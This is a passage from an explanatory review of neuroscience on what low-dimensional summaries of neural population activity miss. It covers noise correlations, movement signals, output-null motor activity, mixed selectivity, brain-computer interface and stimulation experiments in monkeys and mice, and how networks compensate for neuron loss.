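f′ is the change in the neurons' average responses per unit change in the stimulus, λᵢ is the variance of the ith noise component, and θᵢ is the angle between that component and f′. A direction contributes most when it has a lot of signal and little noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron, all the λᵢ are equal and the information grows in proportion to N.

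Now add noise that exactly mimics small changes in the stimulus, with variance ε. If the information was I₀ without it, the formula gives

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

which can never exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.01 and I₀ = N, the information is 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. Theorists call noise of this kind a differential correlation. Noise on the stimulus itself produces it, which is why information levelled off in Tatsukawa and Teramae's model. Moosavi and colleagues prove that if information rises towards a limit as an experimenter samples more neurons from one fixed population, the noise must contain a differential correlation.

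Even a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can be useful if its noise is correlated with that of a neuron that does. A readout can use the unresponsive neuron to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. For two neurons with equally strong noise and a noise correlation of ρ, adding the unresponsive one multiplies the information about the stimulus by 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. An analysis that kept only the responsive neurons would miss this gain.

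Moosavi and colleagues examined which case applies in a real brain by reanalysing recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. The mice viewed gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, and the analysis measured how well the neurons' activity distinguished tilts above 45 degrees from the rest. In the mouse they describe in most detail, the variance of the nth noise component fell as n^(−1.164). The share of the signal that lay along a component, cos²θ, was proportional to the component's variance raised to the power 1.415. The largest noise components therefore overlapped most with the signal, which could in principle limit the information about tilt in the activity.

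Substituting both power laws into the formula makes the contribution of the nth component proportional to n^(−0.48). The total information therefore grows roughly as N^0.52, so ten times as many neurons provide about 3.3 times as much information. The total would level off only if the exponent for the contributions were below −1, which would require the overlap to grow as the variance raised to a power above 1.86. After the group corrected for the limited number of trials, the power relating overlap to variance was below the critical value in all five mice.

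The small components supply most of this information. If the two power laws held exactly for every component of a 10,000-neuron population, the largest 100 would hold about 72% of the noise variance but provide only about 9% of the information about tilt. Discarding small components can also make information appear to saturate when it does not. Rumyantsev and colleagues had reported saturation using a method that first reduces the number of dimensions. Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated activity in which information theoretically grows without limit, and the information appeared to saturate there too.

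Information about a grating cannot actually grow forever, because the brain can't learn more about it than the eye transmits. The result also assumes that the power laws hold beyond the recorded populations, and that a readout uses thousands of small components optimally. It is unknown whether any brain area reads visual cortex this way.

### Movement signals in activity that looked like noise

In these calculations, noise means everything that differs between showings of a similar stimulus. Humphries points out that this variation is noise to the observer but not to the brain. In awake mice, much of it is related to movement.

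Stringer and colleagues filmed the faces of the mice during the spontaneous recordings and tried to predict the neural activity from the video. They concentrated on the first 128 shared components, which held about 86% of the reliable variance but which Humphries counts as only about 1% of those possible. The total variance in these components divides as follows:

| Part of the variance in the first 128 components | Share |
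|---|---|
| Independent noise | 33% |
| Predicted from 16 dimensions of facial motion | 21% |
| Reliable, but not predicted from the face | 46% |

Facial motion therefore accounted for 31% of the reliable variance. The usual measures of arousal (running speed, pupil size and whisking) predicted only 11% of the total variance, so an experimenter who measured just those would have missed about half of the movement-related activity. Stringer and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 46% may reflect movements the camera did not capture, or internal states such as motivation.

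The group also recorded from areas between the frontal cortex and the midbrain, with eight electrode probes in each of three mice. Facial motion predicted an average of 22% of the total variance across these areas, and 36% in the thalamus.

Movement signals are also strong when an animal performs a task. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) used video and other sensors to track the movements of animals expert at a task while imaging their cortex. Movements, especially those the task did not require, dominated activity across the cortex. Much of this activity would have looked like random variation between trials in an analysis that included only the stimuli and the animals' choices.

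In mouse visual cortex, the same neurons carry signals about images and movement, but the two signals lie in almost perpendicular directions. Stringer and colleagues found that the directions related to behaviour contained only 11% of the variance that images produced, nearly all of it along one direction in which most of the population rose or fell together. They then trained a decoder to identify which of 32 images a mouse was seeing. It was wrong 10% of the time when it used 32 dimensions that carried only stimulus signals, and 57% of the time when it used 32 that carried only behavioural signals, which was no better than with randomly chosen dimensions. A downstream area could therefore decode the image with little interference from movement.

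Neural responses can look unstable when an analysis ignores the animal's behaviour. Responses to the same stimulus change over hours and days, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadeh and Clopath (2022) reanalysed recordings from mice that saw a 30-second film repeatedly, in two blocks more than an hour apart. The responses changed most in mice whose average pupil size changed most between the blocks, and stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour changed little. Part of the apparent drift was therefore a reliable effect of the animal's state.

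A summary can also hide movement signals by combining neurons that respond in opposite ways. Jones, Barfield and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics*, reanalysed Stringer and colleagues' recordings and averaged the activity of small groups of similar neurons. Correlations between these averages and the animal's behaviour ranged from 0.9 to −0.75. The average over all the neurons, a one-number summary of the population, correlated only very weakly with behaviour.

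The mouse results may not apply to primates. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, looked for the same effect in macaques and found very little. Even in mice, movements don't explain every signal that might be cognitive. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that posture and movement alone could not fully account for one frontal area's signals about earlier trials. Task variables, posture and movements together predicted about 33% of the variance in that area.

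### Activity that cancels at the muscles

A monkey's motor cortex becomes active well before the arm starts to reach. The standard explanation, as Lebedev (2017) recounts in *Cortical activity in the null space*, was that this preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to trigger the muscles. In 2014, Kaufman and colleagues proposed instead that its effects on the muscles cancel out.

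Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose the drive to a muscle is the sum of their firing rates, r₁ + r₂:

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Drive to the muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Preparing to pull | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Preparing to release | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The neurons' firing rates differ clearly between the two plans, but the muscle receives the same drive throughout. Changes in the sum of the rates are called output-potent because they affect the muscle, while changes in the difference between the rates that leave the sum unchanged have no effect on it and are called output-null.

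The difference can still determine the movement that follows. Suppose that a signal to move rotates the deviation from rest by a quarter turn, as Churchland and colleagues' account of motor cortex suggests. For pulling, the deviation (10, −10) becomes (10, 10), and the drive rises to 60. For releasing, (−10, 10) becomes (−10, −10), and the drive falls to 20. A summary that kept only the sum would reproduce the muscle's drive perfectly during preparation. But if it replaced the full activity, the signal to move would have no deviation to rotate, and the arm would stay still.

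Kaufman and colleagues looked for this cancellation in monkeys that saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching. During the wait, changes in motor cortex activity largely cancelled out at the muscles. They also found evidence of the same mechanism between premotor and motor cortex, which would largely explain why preparatory activity is weaker in motor cortex.

Some cancellation is inevitable when there are more neurons than muscles. With 100 neurons and ten muscles, at least 90 dimensions have no effect on any muscle, so activity in random directions would be mostly output-null. The evidence for a special mechanism is therefore convincing only if preparatory activity affects the muscles less than random activity would.

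Whether activity is output-null also depends on what receives it. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, a study of licking in mice, defines the movement dimensions by their similarity to activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive the tongue and face. Activity that is null for those nuclei could still strongly affect another brain area.

*Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review, treats output-null activity as essential to the computation even though it does not drive movement directly. But keeping activity in the null directions may be difficult. In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, the activity of a simulated motor cortex strays outside these directions early in preparation before settling into them, which makes the simulated hand drift unless another mechanism blocks the output. Feedback within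 the circuit can prevent the drift, but a simple fixed sequence of commands cannot.

Preparation works differently in at least one part of the brain. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied an area that helps monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the movement, which is evidence that they were not output-null. They propose that the area sets a gain, a number that multiplies the effect of visual motion on the eyes. A high gain has no effect until there is visual motion, so the eyes can stay still without cancellation. Lebedev also argues that Kaufman and colleagues' model seems to contradict some earlier results from motor cortex.

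Output-null activity need not be small, as the time-related components in Gallego and colleagues' wrist tasks suggest. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from monkeys performing a demanding force-tracking task with only one external degree of freedom. Their motor cortex activity had far more dimensions than researchers have traditionally assumed. The force alone cannot show what the extra dimensions do, though some may control individual muscles or select a strategy.

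### Mixed selectivity and the exclusive-or problem

A linear readout sometimes needs a dimension that contains very little variance. Miller and Fusi (2013) give an example from a picture-memory task. An animal sees picture A or B, then picture A′ or B′, and must respond only if the two belong together (A with A′, or B with B′). This is a form of the exclusive-or problem, because the correct response depends on the combination of pictures and neither picture is informative by itself.

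Suppose neuron 1 fires at a rate of 1 for A and 0 for B, and neuron 2 fires at 1 for A′ and 0 for B′. A linear readout responds when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold T. The task then requires:

- A with A′: w₁ + w₂ > T
- B with B′: 0 > T
- A with B′: w₁ ≤ T
- B with A′: w₂ ≤ T

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2T, but adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2T, so no choice of weights satisfies both. Geometrically, the four states are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

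Miller and Fusi solve the problem by adding a third neuron that fires at 1 when A′ follows A and at 0 otherwise. This lifts one corner of the square into a third dimension. The readout −x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ equals 0 for both matching pairs and −1 for both mismatches, so a threshold of −0.5 solves the task. The third neuron has mixed selectivity because it responds to a nonlinear combination of variables.

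The new dimension can account for very little of the variance. If the third neuron fires at 0.1 instead of 1, and all four pairs are equally common, the first two principal components explain 99.9% of the variance. But no linear readout of those two components can solve the task, because the four states form a near-square when projected onto them. A linear readout of the full activity can still solve it by giving the third neuron ten times as much weight. This also multiplies the neuron's noise by ten, so a weak dimension is useful only if its noise is weak too.

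More dimensions let a linear readout solve more tasks. Ten experimental conditions can be divided into two groups in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If the ten activity patterns span three dimensions, a linear readout can produce at most 260 of these divisions. Five dimensions allow up to 764, and nine allow all 1,024. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) conclude that mixed selectivity lets a simple readout generate a huge number of responses, which populations of highly specialised neurons do not allow because they are low-dimensional. However, mixed selectivity also separates similar inputs that the animal may need to treat alike.

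In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) looked for these extra dimensions in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. A set of c experimental conditions can be divided into two groups in 2^c ways. To estimate dimensionality, the researchers counted how many of these divisions a linear classifier could reproduce accurately from the neurons' activity, and took the base-2 logarithm of that count. The recorded activity was high-dimensional on correct trials, and its dimensionality fell when the monkeys made errors.

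We would expect this if the monkeys needed the extra dimensions, but it is only a correlation. A monkey that stops paying attention may forget the objects, which could lower the dimensionality and cause the error even if no other brain area used the mixed signals. The estimated dimensionality also falls when responses become noisier, because the classifier then reproduces fewer divisions accurately, even if the average responses span as many dimensions as before. To establish a causal role, an experimenter would have to remove the mixed signals while preserving the information about each object.

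The result also concerns the number of dimensions rather than the variance in each, so it does not show that the monkeys relied on low-variance activity in particular. Direct evidence that small features matter comes mainly from artificial networks, where researchers can delete such features.

### Why a decodable signal need not be used

A successful decoder shows that a signal can be extracted from the recorded activity, but the brain may contain no readout that extracts it. For example, researchers can decode movement signals almost everywhere in the mouse brain, but *Facemap*, which presents a tool for predicting neural activity from video of the face, describes the function of these signals as still poorly understood.

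*A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* reports that 47% of the neurons recorded in the visual cortex of mice changed their activity when the mice fidgeted, making brief movements that resemble a startle. Fidgeting did not change the neurons' visual responses. The signal may help other brain areas distinguish motion in the world from the animal's own movement, or it may be a by-product of connections that spread information about arousal widely.

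Recordings from the area alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. Two brains could have identical activity in visual cortex but differ in whether the connections to the next area give the movement signal any weight. Any decoder trained on visual cortex would perform equally well in both brains.

Recording the next area would help, but the two areas could be correlated because a third area drives both. A correlation with the animal's choices has the same weakness, as the error trials in prefrontal cortex illustrate. Failing to decode a signal does not prove that it is absent, because it may be encoded nonlinearly or mainly in unrecorded neurons. A direct test has to change activity along the direction in question without changing it along the others, and measure whether behaviour changes.

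## Experiments that steer brain activity outside the summary

Recordings from a restricted task cannot show whether a circuit is unable to leave its usual dimensions or the task did not require it to, so experimenters have to intervene. A brain-computer interface is better for finding out which patterns of activity a circuit can generate, because experimenters can change what each pattern achieves and reward the animal for producing unusual ones. To find out which activity has effects, stimulation is better, since experimenters can push the activity into a new state and see whether later activity or the animal's movement changes.

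### Rewriting the readout

In these experiments, the interface converts recorded activity into cursor movement on a screen. Researchers know this readout exactly because they wrote it, whereas they have to estimate how motor cortex drives the muscles during an ordinary reach. They can also change the readout during a session.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used such an interface with two rhesus monkeys, J and L. Electrodes in the arm area of motor cortex recorded 85 to 91 units (spikes from one or more neurons near an electrode). The monkeys earned juice by moving the cursor to one of eight targets, with their hands almost still. Each day had five stages:

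1. For 80 trials, the monkey moved the cursor or watched it move while the group counted each unit's spikes in steps of 45 milliseconds.
2. Factor analysis reduced these counts to ten dimensions, which described how the units varied together. The group calls this ten-dimensional space the intrinsic manifold, but it is flat, so ten is an embedding dimension.
3. A second formula converted the ten numbers into a cursor velocity. The monkeys used this mapping for 250 to 400 trials and hit nearly every target in about a second.
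4. Without warning, the group changed the mapping, and the monkeys had 400 to 600 trials to master the new one.
5. The original mapping returned for 200 trials.

Let u be the list of spike counts, B the table that converts it into ten dimensions, and K the table that converts those into horizontal and vertical velocity. Leaving out some rescaling and the smoothing of velocity over time, the mappings were

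- original: K B u
- new, inside the ten dimensions: K P B u
- new, outside the ten dimensions: K B Q u

P shuffles the ten dimensions, so each one moves the cursor the way another did before. Q shuffles the neural units before B combines them, so the monkey must activate the units in new combinations to produce the same ten numbers.

For example, suppose a monkey moves a cursor using three neurons, and neurons 1 and 3 always fire at the same rate. Every natural state then has the form (a, b, a). The cursor's speed is initially a. If the experimenter changes the speed to b, the monkey can already produce every state it needs and only has to learn when to use each one. If the experimenter instead sets the speed to neuron 1's rate minus neuron 3's, the speed is zero in every natural state. To move the cursor, the monkey has to learn to fire the two neurons at different rates.

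The actual changes were milder, because a monkey with no control would have given up. For each session, the group chose a mapping that would deflect the cursor moderately if the monkey kept its old activity. On average, the permitted deflections ranged from about 20 to 44 degrees.

### A limit over hours

The monkeys regained good control when the new mapping lay inside the ten dimensions. When it lay outside, they mostly remained impaired. Sadtler and colleagues scored each session from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (full recovery), and scores were significantly higher for inside mappings in both monkeys. They plot the average scores without stating them, but their separate tests show how consistent the difference was. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two types of mapping were equally easy to learn:

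| | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions inside the ten dimensions | 28 | 14 |
| Sessions outside the ten dimensions | 39 | 15 |
| Success rate improved more inside | p < 0.001 | p = 0.088 |
| Time to reach the target improved more inside | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.0014 |
| Larger aftereffect inside | p < 0.001 | not significant |

The aftereffect is a brief drop in performance when the original mapping returns, a sign that the monkey had learned something it then had to unlearn.

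The group matched the two types of mapping for initial difficulty, for the angle between the old and new readouts, and for how much individual units would have to change their preferred directions. But monkey J's outside mappings shuffled 39 units on average, which gave it many more possibilities to search than a shuffle of ten dimensions. For monkey L, the group shuffled ten groups of units instead, so both types had the same 3,628,800 possible shuffles. Monkey L therefore provides the better-controlled comparison. It had fewer sessions and weaker results than monkey J, though its overall difference in learning was still significant.

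After learning an inside mapping, monkeys produced much the same set of activity patterns as before, but used them for different movements. *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019) describes supporting evidence from model spiking networks, in which Wärnberg and Kumar found it easy to reorganise existing patterns into new ones within the manifold.

Some outside mappings were learnable. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that ten dimensions may have been too few, because moving a cursor to eight targets is too simple a task to reveal everything the circuit can do. Using too few dimensions would have made the two types of mapping look more alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

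The experiment is good evidence that the ten dimensions are more than a convenient way to plot the data, because the monkeys had a reason to produce activity outside them and hundreds of attempts to do it, and usually failed. But it does not show that the brain can do without the rest of its activity. The cursor received only the ten-dimensional summary, and the monkeys controlled it almost perfectly, so the summary was enough to control the cursor, but motor cortex was still using its full activity throughout.

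### New patterns over days

Sadtler and colleagues expected that practice over several days might make outside mappings learnable. This is consistent with earlier research suggesting that the brain can learn almost any interface. In *Structural constraints on learning in the neural network*, Martinez and Wang (2015) contrast Sadtler and colleagues' result with that research.

In 2019, Oby and colleagues, many of them from the same laboratories, gave monkeys that extra time. Over several days, the monkeys began to produce activity patterns the researchers had not seen before in the recorded neurons, and some of these patterns improved their control of the cursor. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes the link between the new patterns and the new ability as causal. This claim is easier to defend for a brain-computer interface than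 for an arm, because the experimenters know exactly how each pattern moves the cursor.

The original dimensions therefore limited brain activity over a few hours, but practice could change that limit, so a summary fitted before training may miss activity that the animal later depends on. It is reasonable to call the limit a "habit" only if the word includes habits that an animal cannot drop at will.

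Learning can change the activity behind a familiar task. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after monkeys had learned a new mapping, the activity they used with the old mapping suited the new one better than before, yet they performed the old task just as well. They call this change a memory trace. The activity can change without affecting the cursor because the cursor's velocity has only two components, which leaves eight of the ten dimensions output-null.

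### Running a sequence backwards

A summary can have the right dimensions and still omit a constraint on the order in which states occur. For example, PCA cannot show that a circuit's activity can pass through a sequence of states in only one direction. PCA uses the covariance matrix, whose entries are averages over time, so playing a recording backwards does not change the principal components or the participation ratio.

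Suppose the activity follows the rotation rule that Churchland and colleagues fitted to reaching, dx/dt = Mx. To run the same path backwards at the same speed, the monkey would need an extra input s such that

Mx + s = −Mx, so s = −2Mx

To reverse the order of the states, this input would have to oppose the circuit's own tendency at every moment and be twice as strong. Reversing them should be much easier if the states merely reflected a sequence of intentions and the circuit had no such tendency.

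In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to challenge monkeys to depart from the natural time courses of activity in their motor cortex, including by producing them in reverse. The monkeys could not do this, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, they had visual feedback on how to break the sequence and a reward for doing so.

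The monkeys failed to break the pattern even though they had an incentive to, which supports the view of motor cortex as a dynamical system more directly than rotations in a plot do. It is less clear where the constraint lies. Motor cortex exchanges signals with other brain areas, and input from one of those areas could have kept its activity in the usual order.

This constraint may not be permanent. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that the time courses cannot change rapidly. Mappings that required activity outside the summary also looked almost unlearnable until monkeys had days to practise them.

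### Pushing the activity directly

An interface relies on the animal to produce the new activity. O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, instead stimulated motor and premotor cortex while monkeys reached for targets. They wanted to distinguish three accounts, all of which fit the low-dimensional activity in ordinary reaches:

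| Account of motor cortex | Predicted response to a push |
|---|---|
| Reservoir: the circuit can generate patterns in many dimensions, and a simple task uses only a few | Complex, long-lasting activity after almost any push |
| Low-dimensional dynamics: activity in a few dimensions determines what happens next | Lasting effects only from pushes within those dimensions |
| Path-following: inputs from elsewhere hold the activity on a set course | Rapid return after every push |

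The first experiments used optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons so that they respond to light. In two monkeys, the group activated excitatory neurons for 200 milliseconds at various points in the task. The light displaced the neural state by more than the largest distance between any two states in normal trials. Part of this displacement lay along the 16 to 18 dimensions with most of the task-related variance, and that part was larger than a push in a random direction would produce. Yet the path of the reach did not change. The only effect on behaviour was that the monkeys started reaching slightly later when the light reached premotor cortex at the signal to move. The displacement quickly disappeared after the light went off.

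The rapid recovery is strong evidence against a reservoir. An ordinary low-dimensional model also failed to predict it. O'Shea and colleagues fitted a linear dynamical model to trials without stimulation, and it predicted that the displacement would fade slowly, because normal activity along those dimensions changes slowly. The model described activity in the unstimulated trials well but was wrong about states that did not occur in them.

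The explanation they propose depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition. A simplified network with one excitatory group and one inhibitory group shows how it works. Let E and I be the two groups' deviations from their usual firing rates, and suppose that one step later both deviations equal

3 × (E − I)

Light that raises E by 1 puts the network in the state (1, 0). The extra excitation drives both groups, so the next state is (3, 3), which is more than four times as far from (0, 0). The effects of the two groups then cancel, and the network returns to (0, 0).

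Now suppose both groups also receive independent random inputs of equal variance at every step. The direction in which E and I rise together then holds 37/38 (97%) of the variance. But activity along this direction does not affect the next state, which depends only on the difference between E and I. The first principal component would therefore leave out the activity that affects future states.

O'Shea and colleagues built a much larger version, with 1,500 to 2,500 units. They chose random dimensions, equal in number to 1% of the units, and required future activity within these dimensions to depend only on present activity within them. They then fitted the network to trials without stimulation. When they simulated light on random excitatory units, the network reproduced the main features of the real responses. Activity was displaced a long way, the displacement overlapped with the high-variance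 dimensions, and it soon decayed. A random push has only about √(1/100), or 10%, of its length within the dimensions that drive the network, so it barely disturbs activity there.

Path-following also predicts a rapid return, so the experiments with light could not rule it out. The group therefore used electrical stimulation in two more monkeys. In some sessions, mainly in primary motor cortex, a current during the reach visibly deflected the hand. The neural effects of electrical stimulation were more complex and lasted longer than those of light, which is evidence against path-following.

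The two methods also changed the activity differently. Suppose the states for a left and a right reach are −1 and +1 along some dimension. Light had an effect like adding 2 to both, which gives 1 and 3, still two units apart. Halving both instead gives −0.5 and +0.5, which makes the two reaches harder to tell apart. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) describe a contraction of this general kind under electrical stimulation in *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states*. In their full study later that year, larger distortions of the task-related states were associated with larger effects on the reach.

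O'Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation alters a reach only to the extent that it alters activity within the few dimensions that drive the task. This is good evidence for a low-dimensional mechanism but not for using PCA to find it, since light stimulation moved activity far along high-variance dimensions with almost no effect on the reach. The conclusion about behaviour is also partly correlational, because the group did not choose the direction in which electrical stimulation moved activity, and light and current differ in much more than direction.

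### Few neurons and unnatural patterns

The interface experiments define "outside" from about 90 units, a tiny sample of motor cortex. Gao and colleagues' theory gives some reason to trust a sample of this size for simple tasks, provided that the activity is widely spread. A monkey's failure to learn an outside mapping is harder to interpret. The monkey has to change how a few neurons fire together, but the cursor gives it only two numbers as feedback on all of them. Its circuit may be unable to produce the pattern, or the monkey may be unable to find the pattern in a few hundred trials. The success over several days is as consistent with a slow search as with slow rewiring.

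Stimulation avoids the search but produces states that may never occur naturally. A circuit that does not respond to a large displacement could still respond to a small natural fluctuation in the same direction. Natural inputs can also be better targeted than a pulse of light. For example, Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017) found in *Motor cortical visuomotor feedback activity is initially isolated from downstream targets* that visual feedback first enters motor cortex along output-null directions. The light also drove neurons mainly within about two millimetres, so neurons elsewhere in the arm area may have kept the reach on course. The unchanged reach would then reflect redundancy as well as the direction of the displacement.

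A cleaner experiment would apply pushes of equal, natural size along directions chosen in advance. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* proposes a way to choose the neurons. Experimenters would train a recurrent network to reproduce recordings, then use it to estimate how much a small change in each neuron's activity would affect the animal's movement. They would then briefly stimulate a few dozen of the most influential neurons. So far, this method has changed movements only in a simulated mouse. In a real mouse, experimenters could use it to compare a push along a high-variance direction with an equally large push along a direction that the summary leaves out.

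## Removing neurons: redundancy in brains and artificial networks

In the stimulation experiments, neurons that the light did not reach may have kept the monkey's arm on course. A network is redundant in this sense when many different activity patterns, or many different sets of units, produce the same output. Redundancy helps explain why a few numbers can summarise a large network. It also makes it harder to learn what a unit does by removing it, because the output may not change even if the unit was contributing to it.

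### Why a network might have more units than variables

Averaging over many neurons removes independent noise, which is one reason to use thousands of them to carry a few variables. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a simulated network with far more neurons than stimulus dimensions. Its representation of the stimulus stays stable although the spiking of single neurons varies greatly. Tolerance to noise also depends on the wiring. The networks in *Synaptic balancing*, another modelling study, have different connection strengths but compute exactly the same function without noise. Adding noise to their hidden units disrupts some of these networks more than others.

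Extra units may also let a network survive damage. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) point out in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* that Alzheimer's disease can kill neurons for years before anyone notices, and that the vast majority of strokes cause no obvious symptoms.

Redundancy may also leave room for learning, because a network can change its output-null activity without disrupting what it already does. Monkeys in Losey and colleagues' study did something like this when they learned a new cursor mapping.

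### One dimension, a hundred neurons

Suppose 100 neurons carry a single signal x by all firing at a rate of x, and a readout averages them:

output = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀) / 100

When x is 1, the output is 1. If 20 of the 100 neurons die, the output falls to 80/100 = 0.8. If each remaining neuron then fires 25% faster, the output returns to 80 × 1.25 / 100 = 1.

One dimension describes the activity throughout, because all the surviving neurons rise and fall together. It would describe one neuron or a million equally well, so it doesn't show how many neurons there are or what happens when some die. Removing any single neuron lowers the output by 1% if the others don't adjust, and has no effect if they do. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time, putting each back before removing the next, would conclude that none of the 100 mattered, although the output depends entirely on the group.

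The axis changes because PCA gives all 100 neurons equal weight before the loss but gives the dead ones none afterwards. If the experimenter keeps using the old axis, the position along it is still the same function of x, because it is proportional to the output. However, the old axis now explains only 80% of the variance. A fall in explained variance after damage therefore need not mean that the network has lost function.

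Restoring the average may not restore its precision. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation equal to its firing rate, the output's standard deviation at x = 1 rises from 0.1 (1/√100) to about 0.112 (1/√80).

### How inhibition can redistribute activity

Barrett and colleagues show how the surviving neurons could adjust immediately, without any change in their connections. In their simplest example, two neurons each fire at 150 spikes per second, and a downstream area adds their rates to get 300. If one neuron dies, the downstream area could double the weight it gives to the survivor, or the survivor could double its rate. Their theory concerns the second solution, in which the downstream weights stay the same.

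They assume that the network's firing rates minimise a loss, which for two neurons is

(x − r₁ − r₂)² + β(r₁² + r₂²)

The first term is the squared error of the readout. The second penalises firing and, for a given total rate, is smallest when the two neurons fire equally. Setting the derivatives to zero gives r₁ = r₂ = x/(2 + β). If neuron 1 dies, r₁ must be zero, and the minimum moves to r₂ = x/(1 + β). With x = 300 and β = 0.01, neuron 2's rate rises from about 149 to 297 spikes per second, and the readout barely changes.

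Inhibition can produce this shift. Each neuron's voltage measures the part of the readout's error that the neuron could correct, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Its spike corrects the error and inhibits other neurons that would have made the same correction. If the neuron dies, that inhibition stops, so the others reach their thresholds more often without the network having to detect the death.

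With several signals, each neuron i has a list of weights Dᵢ that specifies how its firing moves the readout. Leaving out the cost of firing, its voltage is

Vᵢ = Dᵢ · x − Σₖ (Dᵢ · Dₖ) rₖ

The connection from neuron k to neuron i is therefore −Dᵢ · Dₖ. Neurons that move the readout in similar directions inhibit each other, and neurons that move it in perpendicular directions have no connection. With M signals, this connection matrix has rank at most M, so the network is low-rank. The same connections that limit the network to a few dimensions also make it resistant to damage.

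In a simulation with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, Barrett and colleagues removed 75% of the excitatory neurons and then 75% of the inhibitory ones. The readout still followed the signal with the same weights.

### When compensation fails

Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, which limits how well the remaining neurons can compensate for lost ones. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary. They simulated 32 neurons that carried two signals, each of which could be positive or negative. The readout remained accurate after they removed 25% of the neurons. They then removed more, up to 50%, including all those that could push the readout of the first signal below zero. That readout failed whenever the signal was negative, while the readout of the second signal was largely unaffected.

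Random losses do less harm, because they rarely eliminate every neuron that pushes in one direction. The same network tolerated the random loss of 70–80% of its neurons when firing rates had no limit, but only 40–50% when no neuron could exceed 80 spikes per second. Similarly, in the hundred-neuron example, if no neuron can fire at more than twice its normal rate, the remaining neurons can make up for the loss of at most 50.

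A network can have more neurons than signals and still be unable to compensate for losing one. If four neurons carry two signals and push the readout left, right, up and down, the loss of any one leaves a direction that no other neuron can cover. In *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks*, Calaim, Dehmelt and colleagues (2022) trained a conventional network of 1,000 units to generate a two-dimensional oscillation, and its performance declined rapidly under small disturbances. A spiking network that began with only ten neurons, but coordinated their spikes to correct errors, withstood several disturbances at once. Both outputs had two dimensions, so nobody could have predicted from the dimension alone which network would be more robust.

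Calaim and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. With two signals, the true signals are one point on a plane and the readout is another. Each neuron has a straight boundary near the signal point and fires when the readout reaches it, which pushes the readout back. Together the boundaries form a closed "bounding box" that keeps the readout near the signal. Killing a neuron removes one side of the box. If four neurons form a square, the readout escapes through the gap, but if 21 neurons form a near-circle, the neighbouring boundaries almost close it. Silencing many similar neurons together opens a gap even in a large network.

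Exciting one neuron, by contrast, moves its boundary inwards, which changes the readout however many other neurons there are. Calaim and colleagues cite experiments in which animals detected currents injected into just a few cortical cells. The reaching experiments are harder to reconcile with this prediction, because light that strongly excited motor cortex did not change the path of the reach.

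More neurons can also make such a network more fragile. Noise moves every boundary in and out, and the usable size of the box depends on the boundaries that have moved furthest in. With more neurons, at least one boundary is more likely to move far in, which can set off a burst of useless spikes. Less excitable neurons widen the box, so the network can avoid these bursts.

Barrett and colleagues compared their predictions with existing recordings from goldfish, crickets and the visual cortex, but left a strict test of the theory to future work.

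### Silencing one side of the premotor cortex

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence the premotor cortex on a large scale while mice remembered whether to lick left or right. When they silenced one side, activity there quickly recovered along the directions that predicted the choice, but not along others. When they silenced both sides, the difference in activity between left and right trials did not return, so the intact side had evidently supplied the missing information in the one-sided case.

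If a circuit selectively restores activity along a dimension after a disturbance, that is better evidence that the dimension matters than a large share of the variance would be. The other dimensions may still matter for other movements. The model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* predicts the same selective recovery for reaching. Its simulated motor cortex receives feedback that corrects only errors that would affect the coming movement. After the modellers suppressed activity by driving 60% of the inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds, it recovered along the directions that affect the movement.

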